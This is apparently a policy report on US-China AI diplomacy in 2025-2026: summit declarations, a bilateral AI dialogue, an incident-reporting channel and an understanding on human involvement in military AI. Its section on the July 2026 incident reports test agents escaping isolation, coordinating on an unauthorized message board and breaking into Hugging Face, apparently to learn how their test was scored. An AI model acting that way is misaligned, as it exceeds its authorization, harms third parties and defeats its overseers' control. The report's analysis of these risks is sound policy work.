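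China took part in the Geneva meeting, where its ambassador spoke about narrowing divides between countries. The US government had already criticized the dialogue in February, when Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, used it as his example of the many international forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

### A week in South Korea

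While the US government was turning against the UN's work on AI, it kept discussing AI with China and accepted some language that China also favored. It did both in South Korea at the end of October 2025.

Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30, 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), they saw good prospects for working together on AI, among other areas, and both sides expressed a commitment to "mutually beneficial cooperation" on it. This wording is about opportunities, and the paper does not mention any joint wording on AI's dangers. The Fudan scholars also wrote in May 2026 that the world was watching whether the two governments would uphold the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which suggests that Trump had not confirmed it in Busan.

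Their account comes from a Chinese university more than six months after the Busan meeting, so it is better evidence of how people in Beijing remembered the meeting than of what Trump agreed to. Even if Trump shared a general wish to cooperate on AI, that wish does poorly on the tests of depth. It is too vague for either government to break, and the presidents did not restart the official dialogue that had lapsed after Geneva.

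The leaders of the 21-member Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in nearby Gyeongju over the following two days and adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. Both the United States and China endorsed it. Orta (2025), in *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda*, called it the first documented agreement that both countries had endorsed, but that overlooks Bletchley and the two UN resolutions of 2024.

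In the official text from APEC (2025), the leaders described AI as a source of innovation, productivity and growth. They set three goals: helping their economies adopt it, teaching people to use it, and attracting investment in data centers, networks and power supplies. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. The leaders came closest to discussing danger when they promised to "enhance security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" and when they encouraged public awareness of responsible use. The promise is in a sentence about realizing AI's benefits, though "security" could be read to include protection against a rogue model or terrorists using a chatbot.

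They also left each government free to do as it liked. Reviews of national readiness and exchanges of policy advice are voluntary, and the leaders acknowledged their members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies". South Korea will pay for and run a new Asia-Pacific AI Center by itself. APEC officials are to review progress every year until 2030, which gives the initiative a way to carry out its plans that the Bletchley Declaration mostly lacked. But these reviews will track training courses and investment.

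The initiative that the two governments endorsed in Gyeongju supported a larger AI market, in which both intended to compete. It fitted American commercial policy closely. Three months earlier, at an APEC ministers' meeting in Incheon, Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had given a speech about increasing exports of American AI. He said the United States wanted to be "the global partner of choice" as the technology spread (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). China could also read the initiative's passages on capacity-building and infrastructure as support for its own offers. At the Security Council, Ma had promised developing countries 200 training programs in AI and the digital economy.

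### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth AI summit from February 16 to 21, 2026, a few days after the vote on the UN panel. When the closing declaration was released on February 21, 88 countries and organizations had endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026). The list on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 and includes both China and the United States. It also includes Britain, which, like the United States, had not endorsed the Paris statement.

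The declaration has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Only one, "Secure and Trusted AI", is about what could go wrong. In that section the participants wrote that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects remains important", but did not say what these aspects were. The phrase could cover criminals stealing a model, a model helping criminals, or faulty software in a hospital. As in the APEC initiative, the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear.

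The shared wording shifted slightly away from safety. The UN resolutions of 2024 and the Paris statement had called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In New Delhi, the participants called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust", dropping "safe", which Vance and Kratsios had made into a term of criticism.

The short document also uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It promises respect for "national sovereignty" and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" to make AI secure. For most of the projects announced at the summit, such as a shared library of tools for testing AI, the participants only took note of or recognized what others would do. The document does not mention the UN panel or the Global Dialogue.

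This allowed Kratsios to reject global governance of AI in his speech and the US government to endorse the declaration in the same week. In the speech, he told other countries not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration doesn't require any country to sacrifice its self-determination, but it is arguably symbolic. Brookings (2026) concluded from the endorsement that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures.

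The declaration's passages on access to AI were also useful to the Americans. Kratsios announced programs to help developing countries buy and use American technology, including loans, a new World Bank fund and a corps of technical volunteers. He argued that focusing on "speculative risks" would shut poorer countries out of the AI economy. China had long made a similar complaint about American export controls. By 2026 each government was telling developing countries that the other's policies would leave them behind, and each could cite the New Delhi declaration in support.

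China made less effort at the New Delhi summit than at the Paris one. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led a smaller delegation and mostly repeated established positions on global governance and open-source models, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy. The summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday, which may partly explain the reduced effort. China had already accepted much the same language at the UN, so endorsing the declaration was an easy choice.

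IAPS also points out that the declaration, unlike those from Bletchley and Seoul, omits frontier AI and its risks. Yet Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested at the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. The companies' promises had also weakened. In Seoul they had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release models that exceeded them. In New Delhi they promised to share data on how people use AI and to test it in more languages.

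This trend had causes besides the change of government in Washington. France and India each chose the theme of their own summit, and both emphasized economic opportunity over catastrophic risk. The Paris statement, which the United States did not sign, had already dropped the Bletchley Declaration's warning. The Trump administration welcomed the trend and then made it harder to reverse.

### What lasted and what lapsed

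| Text or vote | What it covers on risk | UN panel and dialogue | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | AI safety in general, and risks to information | supports both | did not sign | signed |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | asks experts to assess risks | creates both | let it pass | supported it |
| APEC initiative, November 2025 | nothing explicit | not mentioned | endorsed | endorsed |
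| UN vote on experts, February 2026 | lets the assessment begin | appoints the panel | voted against | voted in favor |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | unspecified "security aspects" | not mentioned | endorsed | endorsed |

The language about development survived best. Both governments continued to endorse wider access to AI, training, investment and help for countries that were behind, as they had in the Chinese resolution of July 2024. Both also kept using the terms "secure" and "trustworthy". They had stopped jointly stating that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they no longer agreed that the UN should study and discuss the technology. Neither had formally withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, but the longer it goes without being reaffirmed, the weaker it becomes as evidence of what either government thinks.

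Both governments also kept a version of the principle of human control, China for AI in general and the United States for nuclear weapons, but they no longer stated it jointly.

Neither the forum nor the subject fully explains which texts the United States accepted. The same administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, at a meeting in the same series. The difference was that the New Delhi drafters had left out AI safety, gender equality and the UN institutions. In late 2025 the United States promised, alongside two allies, to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but it opposed the UN resolution that demanded this. The August resolution on the panel fits neither explanation well, since the United States let it pass and then opposed the next step in the same forum.

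The US objected most consistently to giving an international body a role in judging or supervising AI, and second to talk about extreme risk. In civilian AI the two objections are hard to separate, because the texts that took safety most seriously usually supported the UN's work as well. China favored a UN role and was willing to sign almost anything that promised access. A new warning about frontier AI was therefore unlikely in a large multilateral text, but one negotiated by Washington and Beijing alone, as in Lima, remained possible.

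## The 2026 AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents

The US and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, two years after the unsuccessful meeting in Geneva. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments have published very little about how the channel would work, and it is not clear that either could use it yet.

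### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. On May 17 his administration published a list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, which did not mention AI (White House, 2026). Under the listed deals, China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year and 200 Boeing aircraft, and would address US concerns about rare earths. The two governments would set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The list also covered Iran and North Korea.

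China announced the AI dialogue two days later, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question at a daily briefing. He said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would talk about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the good of humanity, but he did not name a particular danger.

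Bessent gave the American account in a CNBC interview on May 14, during the summit. He said the delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

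Bessent and Guo were describing the same summit, but they may have meant different plans. A protocol would set out what companies or agencies should do, while a dialogue is only a series of meetings. They also gave different reasons for the talks. Guo presented the two countries as leading powers with a shared responsibility, while Bessent presented the US as the leader and China as a rival that had come to bargain. This was a weaker start than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published in nearly the same words on the day of the meeting.

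### Models that can find software flaws

The most powerful American models had recently become more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, can find flaws in software. At an event in Washington in April, Bessent praised it as a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*.

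A flaw of this kind is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading a bank's records or shutting down a pump. Someone who finds the flaw can use it to break in or report it so that the program's makers can fix it. A model that finds many flaws quickly helps both attackers and defenders, and the result depends largely on who gets to each flaw first. American and Chinese organizations run much of the same software, so a criminal group with such a model could attack either country. This gives both governments a reason to keep the model away from criminals.

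However, each government may also want to use such a model to spy on the other. The protocol that Bessent described concerned only non-state actors, so it would have left both governments free to do that. Its narrow scope made it easier to agree on, but left out the use of these models that the two governments had most reason to fear from each other.

The link between Mythos and the talks is an inference, based on Bessent praising the model in April and announcing a protocol for the most powerful models a month later. Lawder and Chiacu reported that by November he also saw a danger from China, telling CNBC that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

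### Preparations through the trade talks

The trade negotiators prepared the dialogue, and Chinese officials said little about it in public. When asked whether a dialogue was coming, they said only that the two sides were in touch about AI, according to a September 7 report on China.com.cn (2026), a state-run news site.

Some details come from 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Wang writes that on September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. China responded but did not withdraw from the talks. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng met for eight hours on September 20 at the New York headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Greer had made clear that US controls on chip exports were not on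 the agenda.

Chinese officials had protested against the controls at the Geneva meeting, but in September 2026 they took part even though the Americans had excluded the subject. They may have found this easier because the negotiation also covered tariffs, so China could hope to gain something else.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, described the New York meeting on September 24. It was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations and also covered tariff cuts and the new trade and investment boards. The two sides also held "their first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" must mean first within the trade talks, since officials had already met about AI in Geneva.

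Putting AI into the trade talks had practical advantages. The negotiators were senior, knew each other and met often, whereas the Geneva dialogue had no regular schedule and never reached a second round. But trade negotiators are not specialists in testing AI models, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks. The trade truce was also fragile. According to Wu, Trump and Xi extended it by only two months at the September summit.

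### The cargo ship

In the Huxiu commentary, Wang also suggests a more alarming reason for the agreement, based on a September 18 CNN story. During the US war with Iran in the spring, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter.

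Wang points out that the negotiators met in New York two days after the story appeared. The story's publication cannot explain the meeting, because Bessent had been discussing AI with Chinese officials since May and journalists already knew of plans for a dialogue in mid-September. The incident itself may have worried American officials months before the public heard of it. But, as Wang acknowledges, neither government has connected the incident to the channel, so the timing is weak evidence of a link.

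The case shows a kind of accident that an AI incident channel could easily miss. If the operation had gone ahead, China would have seen armed Americans boarding one of its ships, with no way of knowing that a chatbot had made a mistake. The American officers believed the report, so they would have had no reason to call the boarding an AI incident. A line between the two militaries would have been more useful in the first hours. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, Wu reported, but they announced it separately from the AI channel.

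### The two texts of September 26

Xi's state visit ended on Friday, September 25. The White House published its account late that night as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own on Saturday as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the main terms on AI, taking the American wording from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and the Chinese terms from *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

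| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) |
| What the talks cover | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a communication channel for AI-related incidents |

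The terms match except for the name and the date. China's reference to the "next round" of the dialogue also makes sense if China counted the New York talks as the first round.

The scope, "risks and benefits," was a compromise broad enough to include both the American and Chinese agendas, which had clashed in Geneva. A Chinese official could argue that discussing the benefits of AI requires discussing who may buy the chips, and an American official could answer that "benefits" means medicine and science. The two governments have not published an agenda that would settle this.

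Neither government named a danger, such as loss of control or the theft of a model, although both had done so at Bletchley. The terms also did not include the protocol against non-state actors that Bessent had promised in May, but the dialogue could still produce one.

### Whether China accepted the name "super intelligence"

China has not confirmed the White House's statement that both leaders agreed on this term, and Chinese officials and state media continued to use the old name.

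Guo, the foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 28, when a reporter asked about the mechanism, that China was willing to stay in contact with the United States through channels such as the "intergovernmental dialogue on AI", according to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. He did not adopt the new American term, "super intelligence". The state magazine Beijing Review, in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), also called it a dialogue on AI. Chinese-language media that had to translate the American term could distance themselves from it with quotation marks. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the broadcaster Phoenix on a speech by Bessent in November, put "super intelligence" in quotation marks but not "AI".

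In the public record, China accepted the dialogue but did not adopt its American name. This would fit either of two explanations. Xi may have told Trump that he did not mind what the Americans called the technology, and the White House may have reported this as agreement. Or Chinese officials may have accepted the term at the meeting but seen no reason to use it at home.

The difference in names could matter later because most researchers use "super intelligence" only for AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything. A future US official who read the text that way could argue that an ordinary chatbot or hacking tool was not "SI", and that the United States had therefore never promised to warn China about it. The Chinese wording is less open to this argument because its meaning does not depend on how one administration uses a term.

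### A narrow agreement

The reporter who questioned Guo on September 28 said the new mechanism looked more like the limited American approach to AI governance than the broad one China had long favored, and asked whether China was changing its position.

Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and presented the dialogue with Washington as something China was also willing to do. By his account, China gave up nothing, because it could talk to the Americans about incidents and still seek broader rules at the UN.

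At the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May, Bessent had used the same word, "guardrails", for what the two delegations were discussing. An incident channel was compatible with Trump's reluctance because it does not restrict what companies may build or commit a government to preventing accidents.

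In his Shanghai speech, Xi had asked for more than this, including early-warning systems and keeping AI under human control. The incident channel is somewhat similar to an early-warning system, but keeping AI under human control would require rules about how developers build and use it, and the two governments did not announce any in September.

### The agenda of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on November 10, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries. Trump and Xi were soon to meet again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported three practical aims.

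One was to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Officials could do this without exchanging the models. They could, for example, compare how they check whether a model will help someone design a pathogen, and how much help they would consider too much. But the details of a test can be sensitive. Test questions about how to make a weapon may give hints to someone who wants to make one, and a company that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. So the two sides might share general methods and keep the most sensitive details secret.

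Another aim was to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This was close to the Chinese phrase about keeping AI under human control, which is surprising from an administration whose officials had mocked warnings about existential risk. Bessent did not explain what human judgment should command. Xi again called for human control in Shenzhen on November 19, while Trump spoke against global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They also reached an understanding there that applied human control to military decisions.

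The third aim was the incident channel. Bessent said Washington and Beijing were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to a Chinese-language Sputnik report on the speech (2026). He did not suggest that it was already working.

He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, was more hopeful at the same dinner. Phoenix reported that he called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, and said the future was bright although the road was winding.

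### The November meeting

It is not clear whether the dialogue met in November. Both governments had set November as the deadline but had given no exact date. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities but did not name them, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

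On November 17, the day before the APEC summit opened, the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the understanding on military decisions was one of the trip's major achievements. Lawder and Chiacu's report on the interview mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working incident channel.

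The officials may still have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. Before the trip, Bessent said the summit would "advance" the dialogue, which fits either possibility. But he was listing successes, and a first full session or a finished channel would have been natural to mention. The most cautious conclusion is that the November exchange is unconfirmed and that nobody has publicly shown that the channel works.

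The timing was awkward in any case, because the Commerce Department had introduced its new limits on rented chips on Monday of the same week. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have another chance to announce terms for the channel.

### What the channel would have done in July

An incident from July 2026 shows which terms are missing. While OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying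 mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The incident channel did not exist in July. Suppose that it had, on the terms that the two governments have published since.

OpenAI or Hugging Face would have known about the break-in before the US government did. The governments agreed to warn each other, but their published terms do not require companies to tell them anything. An American official could have warned China only after a company told Washington or an agency discovered the attack. The company would have had reasons to wait, since it might have hoped to fix the problem quietly and would not have wanted a foreign government to learn about the failure before its customers did.

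It is also unclear which country has to report. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants either side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". On that reading, the United States would have been responsible for reporting, because OpenAI is American. The rule works less well for open models, which anyone can download and run. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, China would have to report it, but the hospital would know about the attack first and the Chinese developer might never find out. Bessent's complaint about Chinese models in cyberattacks suggests that such cases may be common.

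An American official who wanted to warn China would then have needed to know whom to contact. The Treasury leads for the United States, but China has not clearly said who would receive a warning, according to Wang's commentary on Huxiu. The choice would affect what happened next. China's internet regulator could tell Chinese companies to check any models they had recently downloaded from Hugging Face. The trade negotiators could do little more than pass the warning on. The armed forces might focus on whether the attack was really an American operation.

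Bessent described the warnings as "prompt", which could mean within an hour or within a week. On the first day, OpenAI might have known only that somebody using its computers had entered Hugging Face's systems. An official could still have told China that an attack was coming from American computers and that the US government had not ordered it. If the agents had been attacking a Chinese network, this short message might have been the most useful one, because it would have reached Beijing before anyone there had decided how to respond. Explaining what the agents were trying to do would have taken longer, and METR's findings came out the following month. The governments could require a short warning at once and a fuller report later, but they have not said they will.

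The threshold for reporting an incident is the hardest term to settle. Both governments refer to incidents, and Bessent refers to serious ones, but the July break-in was serious by only some standards.

| Possible threshold | Would the break-in have met it? |
|---|---|
| Deaths or physical damage | No |
| Harm in the other country | Only if the agents had affected Chinese users or their models |
| Agents attacking outside computers without permission | Yes |
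| Danger that the other government would suspect a deliberate attack | Probably not, since the target was an American company |

A rule based on harm would have excluded an event in which several hundred agents joined an attack that no person had ordered. This was among the year's most important warnings for anyone worried about loss of control. A rule based on unauthorized behavior would have included it, but might also have included hundreds of trivial cases, such as an agent opening a file it should not have. Officials who received that many warnings would soon stop reading them. According to Wang, the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

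The published terms also do not cover what happens after a warning. China might have asked how the agents escaped from the test, so that its own companies could prevent the same thing. American officials would probably have given a vague answer, because a full one would also have revealed what OpenAI's agents could do and how to break into a system like Hugging Face's. China could not have checked whether the answer was true. A government that had deliberately attacked a rival's network could use the channel to blame a runaway AI system, and would be especially tempted to do so once a real case had made the excuse believable.

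The channel might still be useful without proof. If the two governments come to expect warnings, a government that stays silent during an attack will look more suspicious, which gives both a reason to report real accidents. This only works if both sides use the channel often enough to learn what a normal warning looks like. Starting with a Chinese accident would be harder than starting with an American one that the press had already covered. Officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to tell the US government, which is restricting China's access to chips, that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of several hundred AI agents.

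## The November 2026 understanding on humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Lima sentence concerns only nuclear weapons, and such an agreement would extend its idea to the use of armed force in general. However, the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's statement. Neither government appears to have published it in writing, and China is not known to have confirmed it.

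### The meeting in Shenzhen

The meeting lasted an hour and was the presidents' third of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a public show of friendship. Xi met Trump at the airport, an honor he had given no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump said the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge.

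Technology was a more contentious subject. On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented chips. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the summit. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the two sides were in touch about the meeting. She added that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, but Bessent said the presidents did not discuss it.

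Trump and Xi publicly disagreed about AI that day. Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control and for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted their approaches to governing AI.

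A promise about military decisions could fit both positions. It would limit what officers may delegate to software without restricting the companies Trump wants to protect or giving an international body power over them. For Xi, it would apply a phrase he already used about AI in general to a narrower case. The public disagreement is therefore no reason to doubt Bessent's account, though there are other reasons to be careful with it.

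### Three versions in one interview

In the CNBC interview that Lawder and Chiacu reported, Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

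The first version is the broadest because it covers every military decision an AI system makes, including which truck should carry ammunition. The second covers only major actions, but it rules out autonomy throughout the action. The third covers only the launch, so an AI system could run an operation by itself once a person had started it, which would violate the first version.

The variation in wording suggests that the presidents agreed on an idea in conversation and that nobody wrote it down. If the two sides had agreed on a text, Bessent would probably have repeated its key words, although people speak loosely in interviews and he is not a defense official. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

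### What China has said

China's official readout does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's Chinese-language version reports each president's remarks separately from what the two sides agreed. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump proposed closer cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". The agreed part contains an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the presidents' name for the relationship they want, but nothing about AI.

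The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is shorter. It keeps Xi's sentence about human control but leaves out Trump's proposal to cooperate on super intelligence.

Xi's sentence in the November readout only repeats his general position, so it does not confirm, even partly, an understanding about military decisions. He had said much the same at the White House on September 24, when, according to Xinhua, he told Trump that humans must keep control of AI technology and that the two countries should prevent its misuse together. Nobody claimed then that the presidents had reached an understanding about military decisions.

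The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. After the Lima meeting in 2024, China's main readout included the sentence on nuclear weapons but not the presidents' words on military AI in general, which the foreign ministry published separately later that day. No similar second account of the Shenzhen meeting is known. On November 26, the defense ministry held its first monthly press conference after Bessent's interview. It opened with announcements about a seminar on global security, a naval exercise in disaster relief and a peacekeeping exercise with Brunei, according to the ministry's transcript (国防部, 2026). None of them concerned AI, but they were about the ministry's own upcoming events, so this is weak evidence either way.

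The American record is also thin. The White House published lists of results after the Beijing and Washington summits, but it does not seem to have done so after Shenzhen. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), posted on the afternoon of November 19, Washington time, promotes an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen, and lists super intelligence among the interview's subjects. The White House said the interview had taken place the night before, so Trump appears to have given it before he sat down with Xi, and could not have reported what they agreed.

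Another reason to wait for Chinese confirmation is that twice in September, the US side described China's position on AI in stronger terms than China did. On the morning of the Washington talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). That same day, Xi asked for joint work against misuse. Later, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry said on September 26 that it took the US position seriously and respected the American wording, which falls short of adopting the term.

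Bessent's claim may have a similar origin. Xi probably repeated that humans must control AI, Trump or an adviser applied this to the military, and nobody on the Chinese side objected. Bessent could reasonably have called that an agreement, while Chinese officials could have considered it a remark they did not need to include in the readout. Xi may instead have agreed explicitly, and China may have preferred to consult its armed forces before publishing anything. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

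### The source of "minimum guardrails"

Some coverage of the meeting said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting, according to BigGo Finance. He said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in super intelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

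BigGo Finance's article converts sums of money into yen, so it may be based on a Japanese report, and its English quotations of Trump may be translations rather than his original words. Even so, the phrase is Trump's description of a conversation, and it does not appear in either version of the Chinese readout.

In September Trump said he expected no new guardrails from the Washington summit, but by November he favored having some, even if only a few. The requirement for human involvement may be one of the guardrails he had in mind, but there is no sign that he connected the two.

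### What "involved" leaves open

People who write rules for autonomous weapons usually distinguish three levels of human involvement, and the word "involved" could describe any of them. A person may have to approve each attack, may watch the system work and be able to stop it, or may decide where and when it can fire, switch it on, and leave it alone.

The differences matter most when there is little time. Many warships carry rapid-firing guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically. A missile flying just above the water may be visible for less than a minute, so the guns would be nearly useless if an officer had to approve each burst. If switching the guns on counted as involvement, their use would not have to change. This second reading is more plausible, because neither navy is likely to have given up its last defense against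 missiles in an hour-long meeting. But it would also allow an officer to release a hundred drones over a city with instructions to attack anything that looked like a military vehicle.

Human involvement also does not ensure that anyone checks the AI system's output. The raid that US forces nearly made on a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's error would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions, since people took part at every stage after the error. One person with the time, knowledge and authority to reject the chatbot's conclusion prevented the raid. A useful definition of involvement would have to require those conditions as well as human approval.

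### What "major" leaves open

An action could be major because it uses many troops, may kill many people, or may start or widen a war. An action that is major by one of these measures is often minor by another. Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat near Taiwan mistakes a Chinese coast guard vessel's turn for an attack and fires on it for five seconds. This would involve few weapons and probably few deaths, but it could start a war, so it would be among the most serious mistakes a military AI system could make.

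The two governments would gain most from a definition based on the risk of escalation, since both have the strongest reason to avoid a war with each other. But such a definition would be hard to build into a machine. The boat's software would have to recognize that an encounter was politically dangerous before handing the decision to a person, which requires the kind of judgment that the rule is supposed to reserve for people. A simpler rule would name places or targets instead. For example, the two governments could agree that no autonomous system will fire on the other's crewed ships or aircraft without a person's approval. An outsider could understand that rule, and the victim of a violation would know it had been fired on, although it might not know whether a person had approved the shot.

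Bessent's third version also raises a problem of timing. If the human requirement applies only when an operation is launched, it does not cover later decisions to extend the operation, strike a new kind of target or continue after the original reason has disappeared. Military planners make many of their most important decisions after an operation begins. A commander might approve a two-day campaign against air defenses on Monday and find on Tuesday that the software has added the power stations supplying them to the target list.

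### How this differs from nuclear weapons

The Lima sentence concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people in each country could make and no government has made in war since 1945. Conventional forces make thousands of decisions a day, and presidents leave nearly all of them to officers. The Shenzhen understanding could therefore be much broader than the Lima sentence, but it is harder to define and follow.

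The two statements also describe the human role differently. In Lima, the presidents affirmed human "control" of the decision, which suggests that a person determines the outcome. Bessent said only that humans should be "involved", and in his first version the AI system makes the decision. A person who is notified that a drone is about to fire and has ten seconds to cancel the attack is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

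Requiring human approval is also a greater disadvantage in conventional war. A president loses little by refusing to automate a nuclear launch, provided that enough weapons would survive a first strike. But a drone that must wait for permission may lose to one that does not, and an enemy can jam the radio link it needs to receive that permission. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a program called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships and missiles. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would expect heavy jamming, which would give them a strong reason to let their drones continue without a link to an operator.

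A sincere promise to involve humans in such attacks would therefore require more of the two armed forces than the Lima sentence did. This is one reason to suspect that the presidents did not mean the Shenzhen understanding in its broadest sense. Another is that no official text contains it, whereas both governments published matching versions of the Lima sentence.

### Existing policy on autonomous weapons

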